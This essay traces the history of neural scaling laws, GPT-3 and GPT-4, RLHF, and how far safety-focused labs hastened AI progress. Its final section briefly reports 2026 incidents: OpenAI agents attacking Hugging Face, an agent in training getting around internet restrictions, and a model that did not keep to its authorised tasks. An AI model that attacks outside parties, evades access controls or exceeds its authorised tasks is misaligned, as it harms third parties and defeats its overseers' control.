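*D* is the amount of data, *N* is the number of parameters, and *c* is the error that remains however much of either is added. If the model is too small, the middle term stays large and extra data soon stops helping. They fitted the formula to models with up to a sixteenth of the full number of parameters and an eighth of the data. It predicted the errors of larger models to within about 5%, but their largest language model had only 41 million parameters.

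Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* four months later. They trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that doubling the parameters reduced the loss by about 5%, provided there was enough data. Ten times more compute, used as efficiently as possible, reduced it by about 11%. They saw no sign of the trend levelling off, though they knew it eventually had to.

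The three groups found the same kind of curve, but Baidu and OpenAI drew nearly opposite conclusions about how to use more compute. Hestness and colleagues at Baidu found that data had to grow faster than the model. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that data could grow more slowly, so a developer with ten times more compute should make the model about 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much data. DeepMind's Chinchilla study later found that the two should grow at about the same rate, between the two earlier answers. OpenAI's result was therefore partly wrong, but it made the strongest case for building one enormous model.

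### How independent the three groups were

Neither later group worked independently of Baidu's. Rosenfeld and colleagues call the Baidu study the most relevant to their own, and Kaplan and colleagues list it among the earlier work closest to theirs.

People had also moved from Baidu to OpenAI. Dario Amodei, who guided the OpenAI project, was the first author of the Baidu speech-recognition paper whose model and data Hestness and colleagues reused. Rewon Child, who co-wrote the OpenAI paper, had co-written a different Baidu speech paper that Hestness and colleagues cited. Heewoo Jun co-wrote the Baidu scaling study and, in 2020, a follow-up with Kaplan, which *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) cites.

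Rosenfeld's group and Kaplan's group at OpenAI probably worked independently, although both had Baidu's results to start from. They shared no authors, and Kaplan's group writes that Rosenfeld's similar predictions appeared after it had completed its own work.

The idea would almost certainly have survived without OpenAI. Both Baidu and OpenAI cite a 2001 study of language data that seems to show a power law, and Rosenfeld and colleagues cite several more such studies from 2015 onwards.

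### Who acted on the idea

Baidu published its scaling study in 2017, two and a half years before OpenAI announced GPT-3, and it already had money and chips. But it didn't announce a language model of comparable size, the 260-billion-parameter ERNIE 3.0 Titan, until December 2021. Its researchers had some reason to wait, because in 2017 the transformer was six months old, their language models used older designs that improved slowly with more data, and their graphics chips kept running out of memory. These problems don't explain a four-year delay, though.

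OpenAI did act on Kaplan's trend. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, ten times more than any earlier model of its kind. The paper cited the trend as a reason to expect a larger model to be better, and described the method as similar to that of GPT-2, OpenAI's previous model, with "relatively straightforward scaling up". The cloud company Lambda estimated that the computing would have cost about $4.6 million at its prices, which Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Baidu could all have afforded.

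GPT-3 also showed that models with a lower loss could be better at useful tasks, which a scaling law couldn't show. Kaplan and colleagues had warned that nobody knew whether they would be. Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3 could do many tasks after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. On a test of answering questions in a conversation, GPT-3 scored 85 out of 100, up from 55 for GPT-2. On one general knowledge quiz, it beat models that other researchers had specially trained for the task.

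Before GPT-3, OpenAI's rivals were already building increasingly large language models. Between the summer of 2019 and February 2020, the record size rose from 8 billion parameters at Nvidia to 11 billion at Google and 17 billion at Microsoft. If the record had kept doubling about every six months, somebody would have reached GPT-3's size around September 2021, some 16 months after OpenAI did. This is a crude estimate from three models, and the 16-month gap may be too short because Nvidia had based its model on GPT-2.

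### Whether rivals believed in scaling

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, his 2020 essay on GPT-3, the writer Gwern Branwen thought that OpenAI's rivals lacked conviction rather than money. He admitted that he too had been surprised by how well GPT-3's larger size worked. He thought that Google Brain, then Google's main AI group, was too focused on practical products to pay for such a speculative experiment, and that DeepMind expected to reach AGI by imitating the brain one part at a time. OpenAI had far less money than DeepMind and couldn't win by DeepMind's methods, so betting on scale made more sense for it.

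One way to test this is to ask which large models were under way before 28 May 2020, when OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper. Four later models are the usual candidates:

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Announced | What is known about its start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | Huawei and partners, China | 200 billion | April 2021 | No clear date |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver, South Korea | 204 billion | May 2021 | Naver installed a supercomputer for large models in October 2020 |
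| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs, Israel | 178 billion | August 2021 | No clear date |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | December 2021 | Main training run in November and December 2020 |

DeepMind trained Gopher a year before describing it in *Scaling Language Models* (2021), so the publication date makes DeepMind look slower than it was. But the main training run still began about six months after GPT-3 became public. DeepMind may have started preparing earlier, and Naver may have ordered its computer earlier, but there is no good evidence that any of the four projects began before GPT-3.

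Google is a partial exception. In June 2020 it published a translation system called GShard, with 600 billion parameters, too soon after GPT-3 to have been a response to it. GShard was a mixture of experts, so it used only a small fraction of those parameters for each word, and it could only translate. Google was clearly willing to build a very large model if it had a product in mind, which is roughly what Gwern had said.

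Gwern seems to have been right about what these companies believed before GPT-3, but he underestimated how quickly they would change their minds. By 2022 he was writing that both DeepMind and Google had moved a long way towards scaling. The quick response shows that DeepMind had the staff, chips and money to replace OpenAI. But its record up to May 2020 gives some reason to doubt that it would have used them without seeing GPT-3.

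### Whether GPT-4 had to arrive when it did

By 2022, developers could spend large sums on training with less risk. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the team fitted a curve, L(C) = aC^b + c, to the losses of models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, they used the curve to predict its final loss very accurately. A company that can do this knows roughly how low a large model's loss will be before paying to train it, but still doesn't know how much revenue the model will bring in.

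Barnett and colleagues use GPT-4 as evidence that technologies arrive soon after they become possible. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that the compute for a GPT-4-level model "only became available around 2020", and note that OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. They don't show their calculation, but a rough one gives a similar date. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Nvidia's A100 chip, which came out in May 2020, can do about 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so training GPT-4 in ninety days would take about 25,000 of them. At $10,000 each, they would cost $250 million, about 4% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue that fiscal year.

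The previous chip, the V100, was less than half as fast. A buyer would have needed about 62,000 of them, which would have cost roughly a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the year before. A determined enough customer might have managed it in 2019, while a more cautious one would have waited until 2021 or later. Availability therefore depended partly on whether somebody was willing to buy a large share of the world's supply. Nvidia's revenue also excludes the chips Google designed for itself.

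Even if 2020 is right, the gap was two years *with OpenAI trying to close it*. We would expect a gap of that length if many companies were racing to build such a model, but also if one company was eager and the rest were well behind. To estimate how long the gap would have been without OpenAI, we need to know how close the next company was.

In April 2022 Google announced PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters trained on 780 billion tokens. Kaplan and colleagues give a rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, so training PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, an eighth of GPT-4's compute. If Google had increased its compute 4.1-fold a year, in line with the industry, it would have reached GPT-4's level around October 2023. It announced Gemini Ultra, which it presented as GPT-4's equal, in December 2023.

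On these figures, removing OpenAI in 2022 would have lengthened the two-year gap to more than three years. Removing the company from the start could have lengthened it further, because Google trained PaLM after seeing GPT-3 and rushed to finish Gemini after ChatGPT's success. OpenAI therefore partly caused the short gap that Barnett and colleagues cite.

### Learning from human feedback

The best-known argument about whether safety-motivated researchers sped up AI also concerns ChatGPT. A model trained only to predict text often fails to do what its user wants. Learning from human feedback addresses this. People compare pairs of the model's answers, and a second model is trained to predict which answer they will prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the first model to write answers that the second one scores highly. Paul Christiano worked on this method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 because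 he thought more ambitious ways of making AI safe would need it as a first step. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defended RLHF research against the charge that it had made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. He argued that RLHF had added little to revenue so far, since training a model to imitate good conversations would have worked nearly as well. He also argued that as RLHF became more valuable, it was increasingly "overdetermined" that somebody would develop it. His "wild" guess was that his work at OpenAI, including work on early language models, had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

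Oliver Habryka, who runs the website LessWrong, replied that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated its effect at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and attributed most of its success to human feedback. He also argued that the method was not overdetermined, because the only other lab that had built the same system was Anthropic, which had many of the same people.

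Habryka left out DeepMind, which had trained a chatbot called Sparrow on human feedback and published the work two months before ChatGPT came out. But Geoffrey Irving, a senior author of the Sparrow paper, had started OpenAI's team for applying human feedback to language models before he moved to DeepMind. Sparrow shows that a second company could train such a chatbot, but its ability to do so came partly from OpenAI.

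Habryka and Christiano also disagreed about how well imitation alone could substitute for human-feedback reinforcement learning. Microsoft's first Bing chatbot insulted and threatened some of its users in early 2023, and outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without that method. Habryka took this to show that imitation alone didn't produce a product anyone could sell. Christiano thought Microsoft had trained it badly, since older models without the method had behaved better in some respects. The case doesn't settle much, because outsiders were only guessing how Microsoft trained the chatbot.

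Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the size of the effect than they first seemed to. Habryka guessed total investment in AI in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was 2% to 5% of it. Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have added $10 billion, and estimated that not releasing it would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated eight to 16 weeks, because he thought the extra money would go more directly towards AGI than most AI spending did and he was more worried about a race.

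Both estimates cover only one product, and a laboratory's total effect could be much larger. Christiano thought that if safety-motivated people had done any harm, they had probably done more by helping to train language models than by developing methods for training on human feedback.

Another reader objected that if somebody else would have developed the method anyway, Christiano's work could have done neither harm nor good. Christiano answered that "doing things sooner matters a lot", and that making things happen sooner is the main effect of most work in science and engineering. That seems right, and it applies to harm as well as good. Anyone who credits a laboratory with making safety research possible a year earlier should also ask whether it made dangerous systems possible a year earlier.

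### Staff, catching up and rivals

Besides Christiano's estimate, another reason to expect a short delay is that OpenAI's researchers could have done similar work elsewhere. Ilya Sutskever left Google to help found OpenAI and might otherwise have stayed at Google, which had more chips. But he would have had to persuade Google's managers to pay for a model like GPT-3, and Google had employed the inventors of the transformer for three years without funding one.

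The field could also catch up later. Chips get cheaper, so a company that starts two years late can buy the same compute for less, and it needn't train every intermediate model size. Christiano expected slower spending now to lead to faster growth later. That faster growth would recover some of the lost time, but probably not all of it, because chip factories and power stations take years to build and companies build them in response to demand.

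The strongest reason to expect a longer delay is that the laboratories attracted outside investment. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users in two months, and Microsoft and Google both reorganised their plans around chatbots. The laboratories also provoked one another. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, according to emails released in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Google's best-known AGI project at the time was DeepMind. OpenAI opened that December. Without DeepMind, OpenAI might not have been founded, and so Anthropic might not have been either.

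### An illustration of lost investment

A simple calculation shows how much the pace of progress depends on the rivals' response. Suppose the speed of progress is proportional to the square root of total effort, meaning all the money and skilled work that go into AI. Doubling the effort would then make progress only 41% faster, because some of the extra people would duplicate one another's work. Progress that takes six years at full effort would take 6/√*f* years if effort fell to a fraction *f* of that level.

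The square root is an assumption, so the table also gives the delay in years if speed depends less strongly on effort (as its fourth root) or is proportional to it.

| Effort remaining | Fourth root | Square root | Proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1.1 | 2.5 | 6 |
| 30% | 2.1 | 5 | 14 |

None of these percentages is a measurement. Effort might fall to 80% if a laboratory disappeared but most of its staff and funding went to its rivals. It would fall to 30% only if much of the rivals' own spending had been a response to the laboratory. For example, the three safety-motivated laboratories might account for 40% of all effort and other companies for 60%, but the companies might have spent half of that 60% only because the laboratories had shown it was worthwhile. Removing the laboratories and the spending they inspired would then leave 30%.

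Catching up makes the delay much shorter. If effort is at half its normal level for three years and then recovers completely, the square-root delay is about 0.9 years instead of 2.5. If effort starts at 30%, the delay is about 1.4 years instead of 5.

For OpenAI alone, the first two rows seem more plausible than the third. Google had its own AI chips before OpenAI opened, and had the transformer and plenty of money before GPT-3. The third row is harder to dismiss for all three laboratories together, because DeepMind was a large part of Google's own effort and OpenAI had prompted much of the spending elsewhere.

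### One laboratory stopping, and all of them slowing

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are a small example of what happens when one leader stops. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026). In September an agent in training got around OpenAI's internet restrictions, and the company paused further work on its most capable models. Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

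Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, two days after the report about GPT-6.1. Customers who wanted a newer model could get one from OpenAI's competitors. But both companies must have trained these models before OpenAI's September pause, so the releases don't show whether the pause slowed the field. Any slowdown would take months to become visible, and a pause of a few weeks at one company might be too short to have a detectable effect.

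A slowdown by every leading company would be different, because no other leading company would be left to take over the work. In the illustration, halving everyone's effort delays six years of progress by two and a half years. If one company with a fifth of the total effort stops, the delay is 0.7 years, or less if its rivals hire its staff. AI progress could therefore be overdetermined with respect to any one laboratory and still depend heavily on what they all do together.

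Amodei made a similar distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his essay of 12 September 2026. He called for outside evaluators to work inside each company, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for international cooperation, but bringing in evaluators was the only step he committed Anthropic to taking alone. Altman agreed and said OpenAI would match the commitment. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't needed, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety. The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September covers internal controls and outside auditors but doesn't oblige any of them to slow down.
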